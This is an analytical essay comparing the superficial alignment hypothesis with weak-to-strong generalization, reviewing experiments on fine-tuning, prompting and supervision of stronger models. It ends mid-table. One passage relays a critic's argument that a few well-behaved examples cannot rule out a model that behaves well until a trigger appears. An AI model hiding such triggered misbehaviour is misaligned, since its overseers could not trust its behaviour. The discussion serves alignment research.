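# The superficial alignment hypothesis as a precedent for reading weak-to-strong gains

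## Two findings and the question that joins them

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies train these models in stages, and researchers disagree about how much each stage contributes. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities in the first and largest stage, and that later stages teach it little more than how to present itself to users. That December, a team at OpenAI reported a result that looks related. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained large models on the answers of much smaller ones, mistakes included, and the large models usually became more accurate than the small models that had supplied the answers. The team had expected this because they thought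 the answers would only need to draw out what the large model already knew.

The two ideas sound alike, so readers may be inclined to count evidence for the hypothesis as evidence for that explanation. The distinction matters most to people who hope to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. If a supervisor's labels only bring out an ability the model already has, the supervisor's ignorance is less of an obstacle than it seems.

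### The stages of training

In pretraining, developers train a network to predict the next word or fragment of a word across a very large body of text. They adjust the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve its predictions. The result is a base model, which continues text well but does not readily follow instructions, as Burns and colleagues note of the base version of GPT-4.

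Post-training is everything that comes after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, people write or collect prompts with good responses and train the model further on them. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, and a score for each one guides the updates to the model. The score may come from a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. The procedure is then called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

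Zhou and colleagues use "alignment" for this later phase, meaning fitting a model to end tasks and users' preferences. In AI safety, the word usually refers more broadly to whether a system does what people intend. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) uses "adapted" instead of "aligned" to keep the two meanings separate. The hypothesis is therefore about how much post-training adds to a model, and does not claim that a model's good behaviour is superficial.

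### Three claims in one hypothesis

*LIMA* defines the superficial alignment hypothesis as the hypothesis that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment then teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use when talking with users. The pretraining text includes forum quarrels, recipes, computer code and exam answers, and a base model can continue any of them. On this view, alignment teaches the model to respond in one of the many styles it can produce, that of a helpful assistant.

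Zhou and colleagues infer that if alignment is largely about style, "a rather small set of examples" should be enough to tune a base model. They tuned one on 1,000 examples, and human raters judged its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons.

The superficial alignment hypothesis contains three claims. The knowledge claim is that knowledge and capabilities come almost entirely from pretraining. The style claim is that post-training teaches mainly format and style. The small-data claim is that a small set of examples is enough to tune a base model. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) lists three very similar claims but words them more strongly. In that version, a model learns its knowledge "entirely" in pretraining, where Zhou and colleagues wrote "almost entirely", and a small number of examples can "saturate" performance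 on a task, where they wrote only "sufficiently tune". An experiment can refute the stronger version without refuting the original, so it matters which one a critic has tested.

Each of the three claims can hold without the others, so it also matters which one the critic has tested. Suppose a base model has read thousands of chess games and learned what it needs to play well, but requires a hundred thousand worked positions before it does so reliably. The knowledge claim is then true of its chess, but the small-data claim is false. Or suppose ten examples are enough to teach a model a cipher invented last week. The small-data claim holds, but the model cannot have learned the cipher in pretraining. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point with toy models, in which a single example can remove much of the uncertainty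 about the rule behind the data. Learning from a small training set is therefore weak evidence that the model had the answer beforehand.

The style claim is harder to separate from the knowledge claim, because if post-training taught only style, a model's skills would have to come from pretraining. But the style claim is about what post-training *mainly* teaches, so it can hold where the knowledge claim fails. For example, a company might use nearly all its fine-tuning data to teach tone and layout, and the rest to teach a programming language released after the pretraining text was written. Post-training would still mainly teach style, but the knowledge claim would fail for that language. The knowledge claim can also hold where the style claim fails, since post-training might mainly teach a model when to apply skills it already has, which is neither new knowledge nor a matter of format.

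Raghavendra and colleagues found a similar separation when they fine-tuned models on school mathematics and multi-step questions. Formatting errors had mostly stopped falling after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as they added more.

The words "knowledge" and "capabilities" are also loose, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues complain. Some supporters of the hypothesis point to how few examples a base model needs, others to how few parameters have to change, and others to how much a well-designed prompt can achieve without training. Critics have assumed that if the model had the skill, its scores should level off almost at once. Saying that a model "already knows" something might mean that it answers correctly today, or that it would after ten examples, or after ten thousand. The usual explanation of the weak-to-strong experiments relies on the same phrase and has the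 same ambiguity.

### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Burns and colleagues set out to study a problem before it fully existed. RLHF depends on people who can tell good behaviour from bad. This breaks down when reviewers cannot reliably check what a model produces, and their example is a million lines of extremely complicated code. To simulate this, they used a small model in place of the human and a large model in place of the future system. The procedure has three steps.

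1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct labels for some task. This is the weak supervisor. It then labels a held-out set of examples, which were not part of its own training, and its predictions, errors included, are the weak labels.
2. Fine-tune a larger pretrained model on the weak labels. This is the strong student.
3. Fine-tune a second copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling.

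"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" fine-tuned strong student models on labels from weaker supervisor models, using base models from the GPT-4 family. The tasks were language classification, chess puzzles and predicting human preferences. Students beat their supervisors in nearly every pairing, though the margins varied widely.

To put a number on the gain they defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

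PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If a supervisor scores 60%, its student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has gained 15 of a possible 30 points, so PGR is 0.5. PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor, 1 if it reaches the ceiling, and negative if it does worse than its supervisor.

In this example, a student that copied its supervisor perfectly would also score 60%. On a test of 1,000 questions, the supervisor gets 400 wrong, and a student that scores 75% must get at least 150 of those 400 right. The student was trained only on the supervisor's predictions, so those 150 correct answers need explaining.

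PGR doesn't identify the cause of a gain, only its size relative to the room for one. Because it is a ratio, even a small gain can give a high value. A supervisor at 60%, a student at 62% and a ceiling of 64% give 0.5 again, from a gain of two points. Burns and colleagues first described the ceiling as corresponding intuitively to "everything the strong model knows". The later conference version, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024), describes it as the strong model applying its full capabilities to the task. The later wording is better because fine-tuning on correct labels may teach the model things it did not know. If it does, the ceiling reflects both stored knowledge and new learning, and PGR measures the student's gain against the two combined.

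Burns and colleagues saw two possible outcomes. The student might learn to imitate the supervisor, including its errors, because the training rewards that. Or it might outperform the supervisor, because a strong pretrained model should already represent the task well. They reasoned that a model that can write complicated code should also have some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked. They concluded that "we simply need the weak supervisor to elicit what the strong model already knows."

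The 2023 version limits that statement with the words "for the purposes of alignment", and the 2024 version drops this limit. Both versions present the statement in the introduction as a reason for hope, before any results.

Zhou and colleagues wrote in *LIMA* that alignment might serve "to expose the knowledge and capabilities" that a model acquired in pretraining. Burns and colleagues make a similar argument about weak-to-strong gains, with "elicit" in place of "expose" and faulty labels in place of careful examples. In both arguments, pretraining supplies the ability and a later, more limited training signal brings it out. The weak-to-strong argument shares this claim about knowledge with *LIMA*, but it doesn't require that the weak labels teach style or that a few of them would be enough.

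### What a precedent needs

The hypothesis is a precedent for weak-to-strong gains only if the same process inside the network explains both. In that case, evidence for the hypothesis's claim about knowledge also gives some support to the view that weak labels elicit what the strong model already knows, and evidence against that claim should also count against this view. If the two share only the description "the model already knew it", evidence about one is of little use in judging the other, and the elicitation view needs support from its own experiments.

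The worry is justified, because elicitation and teaching can look identical from outside. Donoway and colleagues say that fine-tuning elicits when it surfaces structure that was present but hard to reach, and teaches when it adds predictive structure the model lacked. Two models can start with the same score on a task, one with the ability latent and the other without it, and both can improve as the data grows. Their accuracy curves may not show which is which. *Bits That Count* reports that elicitation and teaching leave different signatures in the amount of generalizable information a model takes in during training. This is encouraging, but it means someone has to measure that information as well as the score.

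The weak labels may have elicited the 150 answers from knowledge the student already had. On this reading, the student could distinguish right answers from wrong ones internally, and the weak labels were accurate enough to single out that distinction from the many others it had learned. The wording of Burns and colleagues suggests this, and their setting makes it plausible, since they note that questions like those in one of their science benchmarks probably occur in the pretraining text. But having the knowledge may not be enough. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) also treats the problem as one of eliciting latent knowledge, but in its experiments the strong model reproduced the weak model's mistakes after plain fine-tuning on weak labels, and an added refinement step was needed to draw the knowledge out.

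Another reading is that the strong model learns the task from the weak supervisor's labels. The supervisor was trained on correct labels, so its predictions carry real information about the task, and a capable learner can often recover a rule from examples even when some of them are wrong. If this reading is right, pretraining helps the strong model learn the task quickly, but the model did not already know how to do it.

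These two readings are less distinct than they sound. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse a simplified two-layer network whose pretraining has narrowed the relevant feature to a small region of its internal space without fixing its exact direction. The network finds the direction by training on the weak model's outputs, and the number of examples it needs depends on the size of the region and hardly at all on the size of the whole space. They call this elicitation, but one could equally say that pretraining narrowed the search and the weak model's labels taught the network the direction.

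The remaining reading is that the student smooths over label errors, which need not involve any stored knowledge. If the supervisor's errors are irregular and the true pattern is regular, a student that fits the regular part first, and stops before fitting the rest, will outperform its supervisor. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) analyzes this in very simple networks that have no pretraining in the ordinary sense. The student picks up the components of the supervisor's predictions that matter for the target, while the other components barely move from where they started. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) lists candidates other than early stopping from the theoretical literature, including differences between the features available to the two models, and benign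 overfitting, in which a model fits its noisy labels exactly and still predicts well. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) examines whether a student with exactly its supervisor's capacity, trained by the same rule until it has fully converged, could still do better, since such a gain could not come from knowledge the supervisor lacked.

These readings can also be true together, which makes them hard to test. Smoothing helps only if the student can fit the true pattern more easily than the supervisor's errors, and in a language model, pretraining may be the reason it can. The natural comparison is a student with no pretraining. If it beats its supervisor by as much as a pretrained student does, the gain did not require stored knowledge. If it gains much less, pretraining matters, but the comparison alone would not show whether pretraining supplied the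 answers or made them easier to learn.

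## The case that post-training mostly teaches format and style

Supporters of the superficial alignment hypothesis argue mainly that it takes very little to turn a base model into a useful assistant. Vergara-Browne and colleagues group the supporting evidence by whether it relies on few examples, few changed parameters, or, where no parameter changes, a small change to the prompt or code. In each case, supporters infer that the model already had the knowledge it shows after adaptation, because the intervention seems too small to have contained it. The strength of that inference depends on the intervention, and most of the experiments bear on only one or two of the hypothesis's three claims.

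### Few examples

Zhou and colleagues tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 examples, without reinforcement learning, and called the result LIMA, like their paper. They took 750 of the examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves, and adapted the other 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They wanted the prompts to vary widely and the responses to all read like the work of one helpful assistant.

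Zhou and colleagues collected 300 new prompts and asked crowd workers to compare LIMA's answers with those of other models, sampled in April 2023. The workers judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. GPT-4 therefore won outright 57% of the time. These competitors had different base models from LIMA, so it is hard to say how much of any difference came from post-training. Alpaca 65B is a better comparison because Zhou and colleagues made it by tuning the same LLaMA model, using 52,000 examples from an earlier project. The workers tended to prefer LIMA, although Alpaca had received 52 times as much data.

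To find out why so few examples worked so well, the team tuned a smaller LLaMA model on different datasets and had ChatGPT grade the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. Training on varied Stack Exchange questions led to higher scores than training on wikiHow articles, whose prompts are all "how to" questions. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the score by about half a point. Increasing the amount of filtered data sixteenfold barely changed it.

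The grading instructions make that last result less impressive. An answer could get a 6 only if it was easy to follow and used headings, bullet points or numbered lists, and a 6 differed from a 5 mainly in organisation. On this scale, scores could level off once the model had learned to lay out an answer well, even if the extra data was still teaching it something else.

The dialogue experiment is more persuasive. None of LIMA's 1,000 training examples had more than one turn, yet the model could hold a short conversation, although in 6 of 10 test conversations it failed to follow the prompt within three exchanges. Zhou and colleagues then added 30 example conversations and fine-tuned the base model again. The share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and outright failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. Similarly, after the team added six examples with formatting constraints,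 such as a product page with set headings, the model could write a marketing plan to a given outline, though none of its examples was a marketing plan. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model learned to converse in pretraining and needed only a little supervision to do it well. This seems right, although they tested only ten conversations.

LIMA is therefore good evidence for the small-data claim, at least for a chat assistant. It also gives some support to the style claim, since a uniform style and a handful of format examples made so much difference. But it hardly tests the knowledge claim, because the experiment did not compare the model's knowledge before and after tuning, and raters may prefer an answer for its facts, tone or layout.

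*LIMO: Less is More for Reasoning*, a 2025 paper by Ye and colleagues, extended LIMA's argument to mathematical reasoning, where good style can't make up for a wrong answer. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) describes *LIMO* as finding that a thousand examples are enough for supervised fine-tuning on reasoning. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count *LIMO* and *s1*, a 2025 paper by Muennighoff and colleagues, as the same kind of evidence as LIMA. Both papers extend the small-data claim to a harder kind of task, but they are weaker support for the style claim, because a worked solution to a maths problem shows a method as well as a layout, and a model might learn either from it. The experiments by Raghavendra and colleagues also count against treating the style claim as a general rule, since their models' reasoning errors kept falling well after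 formatting errors had levelled off.

If post-training teaches style and adds little knowledge, a model trained on a better model's answers should come to sound like it without knowing much more. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training open models to imitate ChatGPT. The imitators picked up ChatGPT's style but little of its factual ability. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues cite the work in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) as a sign that factual content depends on a strong base model. The imitation result supports both the style claim and the knowledge claim without relying on a small dataset. However, it only shows that one kind of data failed to add knowledge, and other data might succeed.

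### Few parameters

Fine-tuning normally adjusts every parameter in a network. A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the network's weight matrices, the tables of numbers that hold most of its parameters, and trains a small correction to each one. If W is a weight matrix, the adapted matrix is

W′ = W + AB

where A and B are thin matrices with far fewer entries than W. Even the smallest version of LoRA trains about 3 million parameters in a model with 8 billion.

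Morris and colleagues wanted to know how much further this number could fall. Their method, TinyLoRA, uses the correction

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

The matrices U, Σ and V come from W and give the directions in which W acts most strongly. The P matrices are random and stay fixed. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which many layers can share, so the whole network can have as few as one trained number.

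They applied this to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion parameters, and trained it by reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct. They report that accuracy rose from 76% to 91% with 13 trained parameters and to 95% with 120. Supervised fine-tuning with the same numbers of parameters reached 83% and 84%.

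The size of the first gain is uncertain. The paper's main results table gives the untrained model 88.2% on GSM8K, a figure that Morris and colleagues took from another study. Against that baseline, training 13 parameters added less than four points. The same table shows larger gains on harder problems. Averaged over six maths benchmarks, the untrained model scored 40.3%. Training 13 parameters raised the score to 50.1%, training 196 raised it to 53.2%, and training all 7.6 billion raised it to 55.2%. If one accepts the borrowed baseline, training 13 parameters produced about two-thirds of the gain from full training.

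Those 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, so the update can contain very little of what the model needed to solve the extra problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already in the model and that "only the *style* has to change". In particular, reinforcement learning may teach the model to write longer answers, which other researchers have found helps with mathematics. Morris and colleagues offer this as one theory and do not test it.

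They also explain why reinforcement learning might work with so few parameters when supervised fine-tuning does not. In supervised fine-tuning, the model has to predict every token (a word or a fragment of one) of a worked solution. Nothing in the data marks which tokens matter for getting the answer right, so the model uses capacity on incidental wording. In reinforcement learning, the only useful signal here is whether each answer was right or wrong, so four answers to a problem provide at most four useful bits, few enough for a small adapter to absorb. If this explanation is correct, poor results from a tiny supervised update don't show that the model lacked the knowledge, since the update may have used its limited capacity on phrasing.

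The experiment supports the claim that the ability was in the model before this training began, which is weaker than the knowledge claim that the ability came from *pretraining*. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already been through post-training, and some of its mathematical skill may date from then. With Qwen2.5-7B-Math, a mathematics model from the same family, training 196 parameters recovered only 6.5 of the 22.3 points that full training gained, and training 392 recovered 15.6. Meta's Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen's pretraining data may have included problems similar to those on the test. That would fit the knowledge claim, but it would be rather disappointing, since the model would be recalling those problems.

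Training a few parameters is different from training on a few examples, so these results don't test the small-data claim. The GSM8K runs went through the full training set of 7,500 problems three times.

In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) adapted models to a task without step-by-step training. They made up to 5,000 copies of a model and added a little random noise to all the weights of each copy. They scored every copy on a small set of problems from the task, kept the best 50 and had them vote on the answers to new problems. For models of up to 8 billion parameters, this mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning with the same training compute. The comparison somewhat favoured their method, because the reinforcement-learning models answered each question only once, and they also improved when given 50 votes each.

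Random noise contains no information about mathematics, so it is odd that this works at all. Gan and Isola's explanation is that pretraining leaves a large model surrounded by "thickets" of slightly different models, each better than the original at some particular task. They measure how thick the growth is with a quantity they call solution density:

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, ε for random noise, and s for the score on a task. The density δ(m) is the probability that a random nudge to the weights improves the score by at least m. This probability rose steadily with model size in the Qwen2.5 family. Networks with no pretraining scored near zero at every size, even after the whole procedure. A toy network that predicts simple curves showed the same contrast. If it had first been trained on many kinds of curve, random nudges produced good continuations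 of a straight line, but without that training they did almost nothing.

On GSM8K, with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the voting copies reached 86.7%. Of this, 19.0 percentage points came from questions the original model had answered correctly but in the wrong format, and another 12.3 came from questions it had got wrong. So about three-fifths of the newly correct answers were superficial improvements in the ordinary sense, because they only fixed the format. This is good evidence for the style claim on this benchmark, but format cannot explain the other two-fifths.

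The gains may not depend on the thickets themselves. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains and then tested whether progressively smaller changes to the network could produce them. Adding noise to one layer recovered much of the improvement. They then left the whole network unchanged and added a random number to the score it gives each token in its vocabulary before picking one. Each "copy" was now the same network with its own set of random numbers, which arbitrarily favoured some tokens over others and stayed the same for every question. With the same selection and voting, and the same 5,000 copies, the results were statistically indistinguishable from those of perturbing the weights in 22 of 28 pairings of model and task, better in three and worse in three.

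Much of the gain seems to come from the majority vote. On MATH-500, a set of harder maths problems, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct scored 63.3% when it always chose its most probable next token. A majority vote over ordinary random samples from the same model, with no noise and no selection, scored 77.7%. Gan and Isola's method scored 80.7%, and the frozen network with noisy outputs scored 81.3%. Selection mattered more on weaker models because it removed unreliable voters.

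This weakens Gan and Isola's view that the surrounding weights contain experts, but it supports the superficial alignment hypothesis. If the network is unchanged, it must already have been able to produce the extra correct answers. The evidence has the same limitation as that of Morris and colleagues, since most of these models had already been post-trained before they were perturbed. Gan and Isola do report a substantial gain for the base version of OLMo-3-7B, whose training data is public, and that result is more direct evidence of what pretraining supplies.

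### No training

Lin and colleagues compared base models with their tuned versions, token by token, to see how post-training affected word choice.

1. They gave the tuned model a question and recorded its answer, with the model always choosing its most probable next token.
2. At each position in that answer, they gave the base model the question and the answer up to that point.
3. They ranked all possible next tokens by the probability that the base model assigned to them, and noted where the tuned model's choice fell in the ranking.

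A position counts as unshifted if the tuned model's token was also the base model's top choice, marginal if that token ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower. Across 1,000 questions put to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and its chat version, 77.7% of positions were unshifted and 92.2% were either unshifted or marginal. Two other pairs of models gave similar results, with 5% to 7% of positions shifted across the three pairs.

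The shifted tokens were mostly words like "However", "Here", "Thank" and "sorry", which open a reply, introduce a list or begin a refusal. Words that carried facts were mostly at unshifted positions. In an example about a dog breed, the base model's top choices included the answer, "Chihuahua", and the details of the dog's size and weight. The two models differed most at the start of an answer and grew more alike as it went on.

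This is the most direct evidence for the style claim, because it shows where tuning changed the output and what it changed. Its weakness is that at every position the base model is given the tuned model's answer up to that point. Once an answer has begun "Thank you for asking! The", the base model only has to continue it. On its own, it might have repeated the question or invented another one, and then continued from there. Also, if 7.8% of tokens shift, a 250-token answer contains about 20 shifted tokens, any of which could change what comes next. Lin and colleagues would reply that this is their point, since a suitable opening is enough to bring out what the base model knows.

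Lin and colleagues tested this by replacing tuning with a prompt. Their method, URIAL, places the same 1,011-token text before every question to a base model. The text describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, then gives three example questions with answers. They wrote the answers in the style of a tuned model, with an opening that engages with the question, a numbered list where appropriate, and a short summary at the end. One of the questions asks how to torture a friend who stole money, and its answer politely declines and offers other advice.

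Lin and colleagues compared prompted base models with their fine-tuned versions on 1,000 instructions, using GPT-4 and ChatGPT to score the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. The base model Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with the URIAL prompt, while Mistral's own fine-tuned version averaged 4.44. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 averaged 4.74 with the prompt and 4.67 after Meta's RLHF. The smaller Llama 2 scored slightly lower with the prompt than after RLHF, at 4.33 against 4.47. Style mattered a good deal. When the prompt had examples with plain answers and no description of the assistant, the smaller Llama 2 averaged only 3.18.

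URIAL supports the knowledge claim better than LIMA does. The prompt is unrelated to most of the questions, and no weights change, so the facts in the answers must come from the base model. The smaller Llama 2 scored 3.14 for factual accuracy with a bare template and 4.16 with the URIAL prompt. Lin and colleagues also found a case where tuning seems to have damaged knowledge. Mistral-7B with the prompt correctly said that Facebook's parent company had changed its name, while the fine-tuned version denied it.

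The results also support the small-data claim, if three examples in a prompt count as data. But they cover mostly general questions and requests for advice. Lin and colleagues found that the open models, with or without URIAL, remained weaker than OpenAI's on coding, mathematics and science. They say tuning may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and agents that act in an environment.

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked what happens when the training data leaves out what tuning is supposed to teach. They deleted the instructions from the LIMA data and trained two base models, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, on the responses alone, so the models could not learn from this data which response belongs with which instruction. In other experiments, they kept the instructions but trained on only one narrow task, such as writing poems from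 titles, and then tested the models on general requests.

An automatic judge compared each model's answers with those of the same base model after ordinary tuning on the LIMA examples. A score of 50% would mean the two sets of answers were equally good.

| What the base model received | Llama-2-7B win rate | OLMo-7B win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Responses without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
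| Maths word problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Python code | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Training on responses alone came close to ordinary tuning. When asked how the US states got their names, a model tuned on poems gave a sensible answer in prose. The exception was the models tuned on chess, which replied to almost everything with a chess game.

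The experiment with responses alone is the best evidence here that post-training can bring out an ability it doesn't teach. The trained models could match responses to instructions even though their training data contained no information about how to do so, so this ability must have come from pretraining. Hewitt and colleagues confirmed this by measuring how often a model gives a higher probability to the correct response to an instruction than to the response to some other instruction. Base Llama-2-7B did so 80.4% of the time and the tuned version 77.4%. The test is not demanding, since a model could often pass by matching topics, but it shows that a base model can have a preference for the right answer that hardly appears in what it writes. The experiment is closer than LIMA to the weak-to-strong case, where the student also ends up with something its training signal lacked.

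Companies now often mix instructions and responses into pretraining text, so a base model may already have had a form of post-training. Hewitt and colleagues chose OLMo partly because its developers did not deliberately include such data, and OLMo's results were much like Llama's.

"Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning" also tests a method that involves no training. It uses three rules to adjust the base model's probabilities as it writes. One makes the model gradually more likely to stop, one discourages it from repeating tokens, and one raises or lowers the probability of 15 particular words by fixed amounts. With these rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons against an instruction-tuned version of itself, about as many as it won after training on poems or maths problems. None of the rules contains any knowledge about the requests, so the result supports the claim that post-training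 teaches style, at least for the basic habit of answering a request.

Hewitt and colleagues nevertheless warn against reading too much into a small number of changed tokens. A weak chess program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but working out which of the other 5% to change, and to what, could take most of the skill in chess. They wrote the three rules to test whether the changes that turn a base model into an assistant are simple to work out, as well as few. Some of them are, but the model with the rules still lost about three in four comparisons to one trained on 1,030 ordinary examples.

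## The case that post-training also teaches skills and facts

Critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis mostly accept that a few examples can make a base model sound like an assistant, but they doubt that this reveals much about what the model can do. In their own experiments, they test things that good formatting can't supply, such as whether a calculation is right or whether the model has learned a fact from recent news.

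### Preferences without benchmarks

In the LessWrong post *MetaAI: less is less for alignment*, an early critic objected that Zhou and colleagues based their case for LIMA on preference judgments and included no standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning or safety. The critic also disliked how they counted ties. LIMA matched or beat GPT-4 in 43% of comparisons. Raters preferred LIMA's answer in 18% of comparisons and thought neither answer was significantly better in 25%.

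The critic then estimated what would have happened if raters had been forced to choose. He or she assumed that strength of preference was normally distributed and that raters declared a tie when their preference was weak, then calculated the average preference from the published wins and losses. By this estimate, LIMA would still have beaten Alpaca 64% of the time, but it would have lost to Claude 66% of the time and to GPT-4 71% of the time. On safety, Zhou and colleagues had given LIMA 30 sensitive prompts and judged 80% of its responses safe. They didn't give the other models the same prompts, so it is hard to know whether 80% is good.

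In *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, the critic also made a theoretical argument. A small set of well-behaved examples fits both a helpful assistant and one that behaves well until something triggers it, so training on those examples cannot rule out the second kind. A commenter objected that ruling anything out was never part of the hypothesis. The critic replied that the argument was aimed at the small-data claim, and that the whole hypothesis is false if that claim is, but conceded that Zhou and colleagues never defined "sufficiently". The critic's conclusion is too strong, because the knowledge claim can be true even if the small-data claim is false.

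Other commenters defended LIMA. One pointed out that benchmarks such as MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, measure capabilities that alignment training rarely improves. Another thought human judgment was generally better than benchmarks, whose questions can leak into training data, and noted that GPT-4 was the hardest opponent available. Zhou and colleagues had also rated LIMA's answers on an absolute scale and found that 88% met the prompt's requirements and 50% were excellent. These are fair replies if the question is whether LIMA is a good assistant. But the remark about MMLU assumes the knowledge claim, because the hypothesis itself predicts that tuning will not change such scores.

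Raghavendra and colleagues later tuned one copy of the Llama-3 8B base model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 maths problems from GSM8K. The LIMA-tuned copy solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems, and the maths-tuned copy solved 46.5%. When GPT-4o compared the two sets of answers using the judging prompt from *LIMA*, it preferred the LIMA-tuned copy's answer 84.4% of the time and the maths-tuned copy's answer 0.24% of the time.

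The judge overwhelmingly favoured a model that was wrong on about 85% of the maths problems. The maths-tuned model had learned to write terse sub-questions and a row of hash marks before its answer, which probably looked poor beside a friendly explanation. The judge did better on SubQA, a set of questions that need two facts in sequence. The task-tuned model was more accurate there, 36% to 21%, and won more comparisons, 57% to 20%. Preference judgments can track accuracy, but they failed badly enough on mathematics that LIMA's win rates provide almost no evidence about reasoning.

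A defender of the hypothesis can point out that LIMA also had 1,000 examples, and that a dataset of this size did bring out a good deal of mathematical ability when the examples were about mathematics. But the need for mathematical examples weakens the idea that one small, general set can bring out everything a base model can do.

### More examples, fewer reasoning errors

If post-training only taught a format, extra examples should soon stop helping. Raghavendra and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, multi-step questions, coding or instruction following. Accuracy kept rising, and they fitted it with a power law:

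P = aD^(1/b)

Here P is the score in per cent, D is the number of examples, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. For Llama-3 8B on GSM8K, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66. The curve gives about 36% after 100 examples, 48% after 1,000 and 62% after the full 7,500. Llama-3 8B improved similarly on GSM1k, a privately held set of similar problems, so it had not simply memorised the public test.

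The size of b matters as much as the shape of the curve. On GSM8K, b is 7.66, so ten times as many examples multiply accuracy by about 1.35. On coding, the same model has a b of 23.43, and the multiplier is only 1.10. A defender of the hypothesis could say that the coding score is close to levelling off, and that more than half of the GSM8K accuracy at 7,500 examples was already there at 100. The power law also can't hold for long, since the GSM8K curve would pass 100% at roughly 280,000 examples. Still, GSM8K accuracy rose from 36% at 100 examples to 62% at 7,500, an improvement large enough to justify the extra examples for anyone who needs a model to do mathematics.

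Raghavendra and colleagues attribute the later gains to better reasoning, because reasoning errors kept falling after formatting errors had levelled off. As further support, they report that for Llama-3 8B on mathematics, total errors correlated with reasoning errors (r² = 0.98) and with formatting errors (r² = 0.93). These correlations add little to the separate error counts, because the analysis covers only four levels of training, from none to the full dataset, and almost any two quantities that both fall across four points will correlate strongly.

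Even if the later gains come from reasoning, the model may not have learned to reason during fine-tuning. Raghavendra and colleagues leave this open, writing that models can improve their reasoning in post-training "or learn to apply it effectively". Vergara-Browne and colleagues object to treating slow improvement as proof that the ability was missing. The scaling curves also never crossed, so a base model that was better at a task stayed better after fine-tuning. Raghavendra and colleagues take this as a sign that pretraining prepares a model to learn, a point either side could use.

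### What a change to the last layer can recover

Another way to find out whether post-training is superficial is to allow only superficial changes and see what is missing. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, did this with Llama 2. At each position in a text, the network's layers produce a vector h, which summarises what the model has worked out so far. A final matrix W, the output projection, turns that vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

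scores = Wh

Chen and colleagues froze all the layers that produce h in the base model and trained only a correction, ΔW, to the matrix W, which made the scores (W + ΔW)h. They trained the correction to reproduce the next-token probabilities of Llama 2's chat version rather than on outside text, which might have added knowledge that the chat version lacked. The corrected model can favour different tokens, but it computes h from any given text exactly as the base model does. They call whatever it gains superficial knowledge.

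| Test | Model size | Base | Base with corrected output | Chat version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, accuracy | 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| GSM8K, accuracy | 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| Toxicity score (lower is better) | 7B | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Toxicity score (lower is better) | 13B | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
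| Harm score (lower is better) | 7B | 3.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
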